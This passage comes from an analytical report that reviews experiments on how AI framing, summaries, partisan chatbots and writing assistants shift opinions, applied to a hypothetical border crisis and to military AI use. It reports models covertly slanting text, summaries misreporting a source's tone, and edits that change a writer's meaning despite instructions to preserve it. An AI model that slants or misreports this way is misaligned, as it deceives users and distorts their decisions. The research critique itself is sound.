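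Participants also rated the harms-only summaries as more useful. Xu and colleagues suggest that people see a source that mentions risks as more honest. A stability frame consists largely of warnings, so it might benefit from this in a crisis. A resolve frame might benefit too, because an advisor who describes Belmar's advance as a test of resolve is also warning about what happens if Arden leaves the incursion unanswered.

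Benefits-only summaries had more effect on people who knew less about the topic and on people who trusted AI more. A desk officer who has just taken over the Belmar file might therefore be easier to influence than one who has worked on it for years. The pattern was weaker for warnings, which affected people fairly consistently whatever they knew. A harms-only summary lowered attitudes by a further quarter of a point when it was at the top of the page instead of the middle.

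The experiment's main gap is that no participant read a one-sided summary written by a person. A journalist's summary might have had the same effect, in which case the result is about one-sided summaries in general. Because GPT-4o was told to leave out one side, the experiment also doesn't measure how a model's ordinary habits affect readers.

### What a model writes when nobody asks for a slant

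Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026), in *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, tested these framing habits. They had 1,912 Americans read about the Seattle General Strike of 1919, in which 65,000 workers stopped work for several days, and the Third World Liberation Front protests of 1968, in which students demanded courses on the histories of people of color. Each participant read either Wikipedia's accounts or a default, liberal or conservative version written by GPT-4o. For the liberal and conservative versions, the researchers gave the model a set of political opinions taken from survey data. For the default version, they told it only to act as a historian and teacher.

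After each account, participants answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate. The researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

| Version | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, liberal slant | 3.67 | +0.21 |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | +0.10 |
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, conservative slant | 3.36 | −0.11 |

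The default version had about half the effect of the liberal one. The average shifts by a tenth of a point if one reader in ten moves a full step, say from "moderate" to "somewhat liberal", and the other nine don't move.

This is the closest test here of how a framing habit affects readers. Nobody told the default model to persuade anyone or take a side, and the comparison was with text people might well have read instead. The slant also fits the definition of a habit because GPT-4o produced liberal-leaning accounts of a wide range of similar events, and did so with a simpler prompt too. The equivalent in the border case would be to give some officials a model's ordinary briefing on the valley and others the ministry's own, then ask both groups about Belmar.

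But the evidence for the default effect is fairly weak. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 478 readers, and an experiment that size would detect a true effect this small less than 60 percent of the time. When Shu and colleagues split readers into liberals, moderates and conservatives, the default version had no significant effect on any of them, which is unsurprising with groups that small. But their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence for an effect against that for none, moderately favored no effect within each group. I think a tenth of a point is a plausible estimate, but it needs a larger replication.

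The accounts were accurate, but they may have contained different facts. For example, one accurate history of a strike can mainly cover why the workers walked out, and another how the city coped without them. The influence could have come from the choice of facts as well as the framing. Wikipedia also isn't a neutral baseline, so the result shows that switching from one source to the other changes opinions slightly, but not which source is slanted.

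The liberal-slanted version moved readers of every ideology by 0.18 to 0.21 points, while the conservative-slanted version had a significant effect only on conservatives. Shu and colleagues suggest that the conservative instructions may have conflicted with the model's own leanings and produced a less convincing text. If so, a ministry that tells a model to write against its leanings might also get less convincing text, though the partisan chatbots described later are evidence against this.

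### Chatbots on defence spending

The experiment closest to military policy concerns the US defence budget. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) recruited 514 people and analyzed data from 336 of them. Participants rated how much they wanted to cut or raise defence spending, from 1 (substantially decrease) to 8 (substantially increase). They then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and answered the same question again.

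| Chatbot | People | Average change | Difference from the neutral chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease | 99 | −0.44 | −0.19 (not significant, p = 0.41) |
| Neutral | 123 | −0.25 | – |
| Increase | 116 | +0.18 | +0.43 (significant, p = 0.009) |

(The groups add up to 338, two more than the reported total.)

Wise and colleagues conclude that framing alone, without open partisanship or misinformation, is enough to change people's minds. Their instructions to the chatbots don't support that conclusion. They told both slanted chatbots to "persuasively convince" the user and told the neutral one to avoid persuading, so a difference between a slanted chatbot and the neutral one could come from the effort to persuade rather than the framing.

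The two slanted chatbots were also assigned the same frame, fiscal conservatism, although the researchers elsewhere describe the frames as pacifist and fiscally conservative. The prompts differed by design in the direction of the argument, with one using fiscal conservatism to argue for lower deficits and the other using it to argue for protecting essential spending.

The facts also differed between the chatbots. Wise and colleagues intended all three to give the same budget information, but the conversations were open-ended and the arguments diverged. The decrease chatbot talked about moving money to schools and healthcare, while the increase chatbot talked about jobs and new technology. The researchers report that some liberals raised their rating after learning something new from the increase chatbot, such as the military's role in infrastructure.

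The experiment is still useful for a different question because it paired one broad frame with two opposite recommendations. People's ratings differed by 0.63 points, in the directions the chatbots recommended. Fiscal caution, like the language of stability, can support opposite choices. If officials respond the same way, the option a model recommends will matter more than the vocabulary it uses.

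Even as a test of persuasion, the study supports an effect in only one direction. Wise and colleagues write that both slanted chatbots produced significant shifts compared with the neutral one, but their own comparison supports this only for the increase chatbot. The decrease group fell significantly from its own starting point, but the neutral group also fell, and its p-value of 0.007 narrowly missed the corrected threshold of 0.005.

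The exclusions may also have affected the result. More than a third of the recruits were excluded because of connection errors, unfinished surveys or too few messages. If people who disliked a chatbot's arguments were more likely to leave early, those who remained would look easier to persuade than the full group.

### The backfire that the neutral group explains

A backfire effect occurs when an argument pushes people further away from its conclusion. This would matter for AI advisors because a stability frame could make hawkish officials more hawkish. Wise and colleagues report that over half of the liberals resisted the chatbot that argued for an increase and became more opposed to it, and that a third of the conservatives reacted the same way to the chatbot that argued for a decrease. Their breakdown by political group shows how these participants' ratings changed.

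| Group | Raised spending | No change | Lowered spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals, increase chatbot | 37% | 52% | 11% |
| Liberals, neutral chatbot | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| Conservatives, decrease chatbot | 34% | 43% | 23% |
| Conservatives, neutral chatbot | 26% | 57% | 17% |

On average, the chatbot that argued for more spending moved liberals toward its position. Only 11 percent of them lowered their rating after talking to it, compared with 13 percent of those who talked to the neutral chatbot. Nearly three times as many raised it. The 32 of 62 liberals (52 percent) on whom the argument supposedly backfired didn't change their rating. Some argued fiercely with the chatbot, and some were already at the bottom of the scale and couldn't lower their rating.

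The evidence for backfire is slightly stronger among conservatives. With the decrease chatbot, 12 of 35 raised their rating, compared with 9 of 35 with the neutral one. The difference is about 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 21. More conservatives also lowered their rating with the decrease chatbot, so the conversation may have moved opinions in both directions. Wise and colleagues acknowledge that earlier large studies of factual corrections rarely found backfire, and their own data give little reason to expect more of it from chatbots.

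### Partisan chatbots and a mayor's budget

People follow chatbots that argue against their own side. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) had 299 Republicans and Democrats talk to a version of GPT-3.5-turbo with hidden instructions to be liberal, conservative or neutral. In one task, participants asked the model about obscure topics, including covenant marriage and international unilateralism (a country acting alone abroad). In the other, they played a mayor dividing money among four services, discussed their plan with the model and then submitted a final version.

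In the budget task, people changed their allocations most when they talked to a model from the other side. The figures are average changes in each service's share of the money, in percentage points.

| Service | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans | +5.5 | −1.8 |

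Not all of these changes differ reliably from those people made after talking to the neutral model. The differences are clear on education and veterans for Democrats, and on education and public safety for Republicans.

Fisher and colleagues then used GPT-4 to sort the models' budget arguments. Persuasion techniques, such as appeals to values or authority, did not differ significantly between versions, but frames did. The conservative model's arguments focused more on security and defence, and the liberal model's more on fairness and equality. The researchers conclude that the bias appeared through framing. That fits the models' text, but it doesn't establish that the frames changed participants' budgets. Nearly half of the participants asked the model for its opinion on the allocation, so many probably got a recommendation as well. The difference in techniques was also close to significant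 (p = 0.07), so the result is only weak evidence that the versions used the same techniques.

The opinion task is closer to ordinary use. Four fifths of first messages asked what the topic was, and only about 6 percent of participants wanted the model's view, but participants' opinions still shifted. Among Democrats asking about a conservative-backed topic, the odds of a larger shift towards it were about 2.7 times as high with the conservative model as with the neutral one. An official who asks only for background on the valley could therefore still change their opinion. But Fisher and colleagues had instructed the models on the specific topics and did not hold the facts constant, so differences in the explanations' content could have caused the shift.

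Recognizing a model's bias didn't seem to protect people from its influence. About 54 percent of people who talked to a partisan model recognized that it was biased, and it influenced them about as much as it did the rest. But people weren't randomly assigned to notice the bias, and the groups were small, so noticing it may still offer some protection. People who said they knew more about AI were somewhat less affected in a few of the comparisons.

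### When the neutral chatbot moves people too

In both chatbot experiments, people's opinions shifted after they talked to the neutral version. Those who discussed defence with the neutral chatbot lowered their preferred spending by a quarter of a point. Fisher and colleagues found that, on topics liberals usually support, the neutral model moved people in both parties so far in a liberal direction that the liberal model had no further effect.

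One explanation is that the model kept its own habits despite being told to be neutral. A chatbot that asks balanced questions about the defence budget may still mention schools and hospitals as the alternative more readily than it mentions an enemy's missiles. Simply discussing a budget for six messages may also make people think of other uses for the money. Neither experiment had a group that answered the questions twice without a conversation, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

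If a model's framing habit also appears in its neutral version, a comparison with that version won't measure the habit's effect. Rahman and colleagues compared messages from the same model, so their study would have this problem. Shu and colleagues avoided it by comparing the default model with an outside source.

### Summaries that change the tone

A model can also change the tone of a text while summarizing it. Alessa, Echterhoff and their colleagues had several models summarize news interviews and Amazon reviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, the summary's label differed from the original's in 26.5 percent of cases.

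Part of that figure may be labelling error. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), who wrote *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, told peer reviewers that GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92 percent of the time. If its errors on the original and the summary were independent, at least one label would be wrong in about 15 percent of pairs (1 − 0.92²). The real number of false changes is probably lower, since a text that is hard to classify often stays that way when summarised. But three of the first four models changed the label in only 14.5 to 16 percent of reviews, so the error rate can't be ignored.

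The team then tested whether the changes affect decisions. Seventy people read either original reviews or AI summaries of reviews for products such as headsets and radios. They said they would buy the product in 84 percent of cases after reading a summary and 52 percent after reading an original. That is a difference of 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 62 percent more likely, not 32 percent as UC San Diego describes it. Readers of the summaries would also pay 4.5 percent more.

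These were deliberately extreme examples, where the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that only about 4 percent of review summaries changed in that direction across the four models tested by then. If those summaries raise purchases by 32 points and the rest have no effect, the average effect is 0.04 × 32 = 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because the most common change was from positive to neutral, which would tend to put buyers off.

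The news interviews are more relevant to conflict. All four models turned negative interviews neutral (9 to 13 percent of all summaries) more often than they turned neutral ones negative (7 to 9 percent). This could reflect a habit of calm wording, or more of the interviews may have been negative to begin with. One peer reviewer noted that the study had no human summarizers for comparison, and Alessa and colleagues agreed that they couldn't say whether people would do better.

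A summary that makes a hostile review sound friendly misreports what the reviewer thought, so it changes the facts as well as the framing. In the border case, suppose Belmar's ministry issues a furious statement and the model summarizes it as a measured offer of talks. The Arden official now has a false belief about Belmar's mood. If the official then chooses the hotline, the cause is an error in the briefing. Comparing the summary with the original would reveal that error, but the same check would find no error in a stability frame built from accurate statements.

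### How the studies compare

| Study | What varied | Were the facts fixed? | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | A one-sided summary or none | Yes, everyone could read the same claims | Views and intentions |
| Shu and colleagues | Wikipedia or GPT-4o, with or without a requested slant | Partly: all accounts were accurate, but could select different facts | Views |
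| Wise and colleagues | The direction of the argument, and whether the chatbot tried to persuade | No, although the researchers intended it | Views and users' own explanations |
| Fisher and colleagues | The model's partisan instructions | No | Views and a hypothetical budget |
| Alessa and colleagues | An original review or a more positive AI summary | No, the summary misreported the review | Hypothetical purchases |

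The studies with better control of the facts found smaller effects, though the tasks differ too much for a strict comparison. None of the studies measured a choice with real consequences. Two measured hypothetical choices, but in both the facts varied along with the frame, so the claim that an AI's framing alone changes decisions rests mostly on the older research with human-written text.

### The users' own explanations

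In these studies, only Wise and colleagues looked for frame adoption. Participants wrote explanations of their views on public spending before and after the conversation. The researchers tagged each explanation with values from a list of 14, including security, efficiency, patriotism and pragmatism, and counted people as reframing when the main values changed.

By this measure, 125 of the 336 participants (37 percent) reframed the issue. One conservative first wrote that the defence budget was "pretty much where it needs to be". After talking to the increase chatbot, they wanted more money for military AI, which they said would make the country "unstoppable". That chatbot regularly used technology as an argument, so the participant seems to have adopted its frame.

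The 37 percent doesn't measure how common such cases were, because it combines users of all three chatbots. It includes people who talked to the neutral one, such as a liberal who went from calling the military outdated to proposing a redesign of it. It also counts any change of values, whether or not the new ones came from the chatbot. The labels were not entirely consistent, since one user of the neutral chatbot appears as an example of backfire although the researchers report no backfire in that group. To detect frame adoption, they would need to count how often the increase chatbot's arguments appeared in its users' second explanations, and compare that with how often the same arguments appeared in those of the neutral chatbot's users. Without that comparison, the 37 percent may largely reflect people giving a different answer when asked the same question twice.

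## Does writing with AI change how people frame an issue?

Officials use AI for writing as well as advice. According to the Belfer Center (2025), a research centre at Harvard, diplomats now use it every day to draft speeches and prepare briefings. Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work* reports that the US State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and has its own tool, StateChat. The Technology Modernization Fund's *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work* describes an $18.2 million investment to free diplomats from writing and research tasks, much of it work that supports cables, the formal reports they send from their posts.

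An official who only reads a model's account of a crisis must still describe it in their own words. When the model helps draft the memo, its wording can appear there unchanged. The memo may then frame the crisis differently, its readers may change their minds, and the official who signed it may come to see the crisis that way too. These effects can occur separately. For example, a minister could act on a memo that the model had softened, while the official who signed it remains as hawkish as before.

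### How a suggestion gets into a draft

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) studied autocomplete that proposes the next sentence whenever the writer pauses. Nineteen people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with an assistant set to argue for one side. Immediately afterwards, an interviewer replayed each session and stopped it at key moments to ask what the person had been thinking.

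The researchers describe three steps. First, a suggestion appears after a second or two and takes over the writer's attention. One participant recalled, "now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing". Next, the writer decides whether to accept it, often by asking only whether they agree. Many participants accepted anything that didn't contradict them, especially if it was well written. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Finally, the writer adapts the sentence by shortening it or adding a personal example, usually without changing its framing. Some participants argued against suggestions they had rejected, so even a rejected suggestion can influence the draft.

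Ideas that the model doesn't suggest are less likely to get into the text, because writers who pause spend that time judging the model's sentence instead of thinking of their own. Such ideas can still get in, since participants started with their own ideas and memories, and one typed quickly to keep the suggestions from appearing.

Suppose an Arden official types "Belmar has crossed the line" and the AI assistant adds "which raises the risk of miscalculation on both sides". The official will probably accept the addition because it's true. The next paragraph may then cover miscalculation, and the official may run out of time before asking whether Belmar will advance again.

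Bhat and colleagues also analyzed logs of 1,291 writing sessions from an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic roughly quadrupled the odds of writing about it, which would raise a 20 percent chance to about 50 percent. When the analysis counted only the words people typed themselves, the odds still rose by a factor of 1.65. People took about 31 percent of their text from the assistant but finished only about 7.5 percent sooner, so reading suggestions probably took up much of the time they saved by typing less.

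The researchers warn that their work is "not strictly causal". One reason is that the assistant continues whatever the writer has already typed, so someone who starts writing about cyberbullying will see suggestions about cyberbullying. Comparing the randomly assigned groups avoids this problem. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and loneliness than people with no assistant, so the suggestions influenced their choice of topics.

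### Does the writer's own view change?

In the original experiment, Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 Americans write a post about social media. A third had no assistant, and the others used GPT-3 with hidden instructions to argue either that social media is good for society or that it is bad. People whose assistant favored social media were about twice as likely to argue that it is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction.

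In a survey after the task, 45 percent of people who had used the assistant that favored social media said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written alone. The assistant's effect on the posts was about half a standard deviation, more than twice its effect on the survey answers, which was about a fifth of a standard deviation.

This makes frame adoption harder to measure. Researchers can measure it by coding a user's later text for the advisor's frame only if the user wrote that text alone. If the Arden official drafted the memo with the model, researchers would partly be coding the model's words and would overestimate how much the official's thinking had changed. They would need a second account that the official wrote without the model.

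*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two newer experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. Those who saw suggestions in favor of testing ended up nearly half a point closer to that view on a five-point scale than those who wrote without help. The effect was weaker in a group that instead read the assistant's arguments as a list before writing. Something about writing alongside the arguments therefore adds to their effect.

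The roughly 30 percent of people who accepted no suggestions also moved towards the assistant's view. They weren't a random group, but Jakesch and colleagues found that people who disagree with an assistant accept fewer of its suggestions. If that was also true here, this group probably started out more opposed to testing, which makes its shift more convincing.

The second experiment measured the views of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while those without one didn't move. Warning people about the bias beforehand or telling them about it afterwards made no difference.

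According to Dolan, Williams-Ceci offers several possible explanations, which lead to different predictions for officials. People may infer their opinions from what they have written. An official who drafts a memo to defend the ministry's position might then be fairly safe from this effect, because they can attribute the words to their job. Alternatively, writing may make some arguments easier to recall, in which case writing on someone else's behalf would offer little protection.

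The effects are probably larger than an ordinary drafting tool would produce, because both teams told their models to take a side. Jakesch and colleagues had to repeat the instruction just before the writer's latest sentence, since the model otherwise tended to follow people who argued strongly for the opposite view. Mor Naaman, who worked on all three of these studies, calls the influence "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. He and three other researchers worked on both sets of experiments, so a replication by an unconnected group would be valuable.

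### Edits that were supposed to keep the meaning

Models also change a text's stance without being told to take a side. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) gave nine models human-written posts and arguments on 13 contested topics. They told the models to preserve the writer's voice and meaning, then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favor).

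The models usually pushed texts in similar directions. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's summary, *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion at scale, new study finds* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2026), they pushed texts toward gun control and feminism and away from atheism and the death penalty. The main analysis included only rewrites that kept the writer's position, so it measured changes in how strongly a text argued for that position. Including the other rewrites gave similar results.

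Classifiers produced the scores by comparing each text with typical posts for and against, so polish alone might affect them. But when Tsirtsis and colleagues gave the models increasingly conservative instructions, the push in favor of abortion weakened and sometimes reversed, which suggests that the scores do reflect opinion.

A model's stated opinions only moderately predicted its edits (correlation 0.41). When asked directly, the models expressed positive views of atheism, but their edits tended to make posts less favorable to it. A ministry therefore can't be confident that a model's stated opinion about a border clash shows which way the model will slant a memo about one.

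AI edits sometimes change the writer's argument. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), three models revised 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had written that America was perhaps not ready for the cars because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Claude Haiku, asked only to correct the grammar, changed the reason to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion, which no longer followed.

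Abdulhai and colleagues also asked 100 people to write about whether money leads to happiness, and let 55 of them use GPT-4o-mini however they liked. Among those who had the model write much of their essay, the share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher in relative terms than among people without access (a share of 30 percent would become about 51 percent). Those who used the model lightly wrote essays much like those of people without access. But only 27 people used the model heavily, and they chose to do so, so the difference may arise because people with no firm opinion were more willing to hand over the writing.

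### What readers conclude about the writer

In the largest of these studies, AI made writers seem more extreme. For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues collected political paragraphs from 2,939 British writers and had 11,091 readers rate them. Each writer gave a rating, bullet points and a full paragraph on every issue. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then turned one of these into a new paragraph, which the writer could edit. In the main study, writers edited only 23 percent of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63 percent of the time.

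The table shows how AI help changed readers' impressions, in points on a 100-point scale. It leaves out cases where writers preferred their own version.

| Impression | Change with AI |
|---|---|
| Informative | +23.4 |
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Clear | +9.5 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Friendly | +4.5 |
| Politically extreme | +4.5 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The British study's results may differ from Abdulhai and colleagues' because its models always received the writer's position, while people writing about money and happiness could ask for an essay without stating one. A model may strengthen a position it receives and hedge when it doesn't get one. If so, a hawkish official who asks for help with a finished argument could get a firmer memo, while an undecided colleague who asks for a first draft could get a more neutral one.

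Writers disliked the idea of seeming more extreme, but warning them about it didn't make them edit more or choose the AI version less often. Telling the model to preserve the writer's position didn't reliably help either. Generating several versions and picking the one predicted to distort the position least cut the effect from 7.4 to 3.4 points. But writers then preferred the AI version 49 percent of the time, down from 59 percent, probably because the versions picked this way also made them seem less clear and confident.

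Röttger and colleagues tested the effect on readers' own behavior and opinions with 8,798 more people. In a game with real money, readers entrusted AI-assisted writers with 1.56 pence more out of 20. AI paragraphs also moved readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human ones did. This advantage was 2.87 points where AI had changed impressions most, and was not significant where it had changed them least. The researchers see this as a sign that the distortion itself matters. But AI changed impressions most when the original writing was weak, so those AI paragraphs may have been more persuasive partly because they were compared with weaker writing.

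Small effects on readers could add up if everyone in an organization uses the same tool. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this with people who repeatedly average their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions they read in others' edited texts. Each edit keeps a share *m* of the writer's opinion and takes the rest from a fixed point that the model favors. If everyone is equally stubborn and influence is evenly spread, then

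final shift in average opinion = (1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m)) × shift from a single edit

Suppose opinion in Arden's ministry averages 0.40 on a scale from 0 (reinforcements) to 1 (restraint). The tool moves each writer's opinion 10 percent of the way towards 0.80, so one edit shifts the average by 0.1 × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04. With λ = 0.3, that shift is multiplied by 0.7 / 0.37 = 1.9, and average opinion ends up at about 0.48.

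In simulations on real social networks, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. But no real people took part, and the result depends heavily on λ. If people give at least half the weight to their original opinion, the formula predicts no amplification. The weights of advice that Bailey and colleagues found suggest that many people are this stubborn, although those weights are for numerical estimates, not political opinions.

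### A memo about the valley

None of these researchers tested crisis memos, so applying their results to one is an inference. Suppose the Arden official writes, "Belmar is testing us and will go further unless we reinforce by Friday. I can't be sure, because we have no source in its government." A model that tends to use the language of stability might rewrite this as "Timely reinforcement would strengthen stability, reduce the risk of miscalculation and preserve space for dialogue."

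This kind of change to the text is plausible, since models altered meaning on other topics even when told not to. This version keeps the recommendation but drops the claim about Belmar's motives, the deadline and the admission of doubt. An official who notices can put them back, but writers in the British study left most AI paragraphs unchanged. Officials may check more carefully, because a mistake would have worse consequences for them.

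The minister may then misjudge how certain the official is. In the British study, AI raised the apparent confidence of the writers who had seemed least confident by 18.3 points, but of those who already seemed confident by only 2.6 points. A minister who relies on tone would therefore find it harder to tell a guess from a firm assessment. The effect on the minister's own opinion is likely to be small, particularly if other memos disagree.

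It is least certain whether the official's own view would change. The best evidence comes from assistants that argued for one side while people were still working out what to say. An official who asks the model to polish a finished argument has already done that thinking, and may approve the new wording without believing it. The official's view seems more likely to change if the model writes the opening sentences, because the official may then build the case for reinforcements around stability and look for reasons that fit.

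## Do officers and officials follow AI advice on the use of force?

In experiments, military participants didn't follow AI advice blindly, and West Point cadets resisted wrong advice better than civilians of a similar age. But researchers have mostly asked military participants to identify aircraft or rate their trust in a new technology. There seems to be no published experiment in which officers or officials receive AI advice on the same crisis in different frames, so we don't know how they would respond to a stability frame.

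### Who uses AI in these decisions now

The US military used language models to help find targets in its 2026 war with Iran. Anthropic's Claude sifted through satellite and intelligence data and flagged potential targets for commanders (Lyngaas, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*). The main platform, the Maven Smart System, could handle about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models and 5,000 afterwards, according to the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, whose account is summarized by GZERO Media (2026). Commanders still make the final decision, but Manson warns that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

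The US government has since changed AI suppliers. The Wall Street Journal's *U.S. Strikes in Middle East Use Anthropic, Hours After Trump Ban* (2026) reports that President Trump launched a major air attack on Iran with the help of Anthropic's tools, within hours of announcing that the government would stop using them. On 1 May the Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI and Google. According to the announcement, quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line* (2026), their models will run on classified networks and "augment warfighter decision-making".

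AI advice on the use of force could include strategic advice about whether to use force at all and how far to go, but there is little public evidence that officials ask models for it. According to Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy includes decision support for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution". CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* describes an internal memo suggesting that the military used Anthropic's AI in areas that include nuclear weapons and missile defence. The memo doesn't establish that anyone asked a model whether to launch, since those areas also involve a lot of logistics and software maintenance.

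A targeting tool mostly answers questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a truck on a hillside is a missile launcher. A strategic advisor in the border case would have to say whether Belmar is frightened or testing Arden, which leaves much more room for framing. Campaign planning falls in between, because software that drafts the options also determines which ones a commander sees. INSS's *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering*, from the US National Defense University, argues that officers should learn to recognize this "option framing", but doesn't test its effect.

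### Too much trust or too little

Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants, and algorithm aversion means relying on it less than its reliability warrants. Either can lead to deaths. In 2003, failures in the automated tracking and identification systems of US Patriot missiles, whose crews usually relied on the automatic settings, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the crew of the USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down.

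The largest experiment on these errors in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, they then received a second opinion from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the advisor as either extensively tested or still in testing, and chose at random whether its advice was correct.

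Horowitz and Kahn also scored each participant's background in AI, based on quiz answers, exposure to news and conversations about AI, and practical experience. People with the lowest scores changed their answer in 20 percent of the rounds with AI advice. The rate peaked at 25 percent for people with moderate scores and fell to 16 percent for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that people who know a little about AI overestimate their understanding of it and rely on it too much.

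When the AI's advice differed from their initial answer, people switched more often than these rates suggest. There were only two possible answers and the advice was right about half the time, so it probably differed from people's initial answers in about half the rounds. If almost nobody switched when the advice matched their answer, people switched in 40 to 50 percent of the rounds where it differed.

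It's less clear that participants relied on the algorithm too much. They identified only 53 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to listen to an algorithm that had passed extensive tests. The researchers' measure also counts a switch to a correct answer the same as a switch to a wrong one.

The drop among the best-informed people is partly extrapolation. If *x* is the background score, the fitted curve changes the log-odds of switching by

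1.289*x* − 1.547*x*²

At *x* = 1 this is −0.258, which lowers a 20 percent chance to 16 percent. But nobody in the sample scored above 0.9, and at 0.9 the curve gives about 19 percent, almost the same as for complete beginners. The data therefore support a modest peak in reliance on AI at middling scores better than the idea that experts rely on it less than novices.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The table covers AI advice in the easier rounds, where participants could check it against the picture.

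| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Kept their answer when the advice was right, as a share of all rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the civilians did, even after the researchers adjusted for practice accuracy, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. They also paid more attention to how thoroughly the advisor had been tested. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when the advisor had been extensively tested and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the advisor was an AI or a person. The civilians barely distinguished between the two levels of testing.

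Kahn and colleagues think the cadets' training may explain this but acknowledge that they can't prove it. West Point also selects its students, and the civilians came from nine countries. The bigger problem is that the civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become part of ordinary life. Because neither group answered in both years, no statistical adjustment can separate the effect of being a cadet from the effect of those three years.

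The result is also awkward for the theory about knowledge. The cadets' average background score was 0.41, on a slightly reweighted scale, and the fitted curve peaks at 0.42. They should therefore have been among the people most likely to switch. (The raw averages peak earlier, at about 0.2, which would put the cadets past the peak.)

The claim that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice is based on the last row of the table. I think that row mostly counts people who agreed with the AI. With 236 cadets, five easy rounds each and AI advice in four of the nine conditions, we would expect about 524 rounds with AI advice (236 × 5 × 4/9). The published figure is based on 516 rounds, but there would be only about 260 if Kahn and colleagues had kept just those where the AI contradicted the cadet.

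Suppose the AI was right in half of the 516 rounds, or 258, and the cadets were right on their own 77 percent of the time, as in practice. In about 199 of those 258 rounds, the cadet would already have had the correct answer and no reason to change it. That would account for most of the 229 supposed rejections. The real rate of algorithm aversion could be much lower than 44 percent, and the published totals don't show whether it differs between cadets and civilians.

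*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence of aversion because its task was more realistic. It used a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting. The abstract, which Schneier (2026) quotes in *AI for Military Support*, reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Adding features that explained the AI's recommendations reduced the aversion and led people to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully.

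People seem to rely on AI more when less is at stake. Defense One (2026) describes Wharton research in which people using language models checked the results less and less, and relied on the AI's judgment even when they knew it was wrong. An officer might reject a model's recommendation to bomb a building near a school but accept its background briefing without checking it.

Of these studies, the targeting experiment comes closest to testing the effect of how an AI presents its advice, because it includes explanations. An explanation can make a recommendation more acceptable, and it is also where the AI's framing would appear. But the experiment tested whether explanations help and did not compare how different accounts of a conflict affect decisions.

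### When AI has more authority

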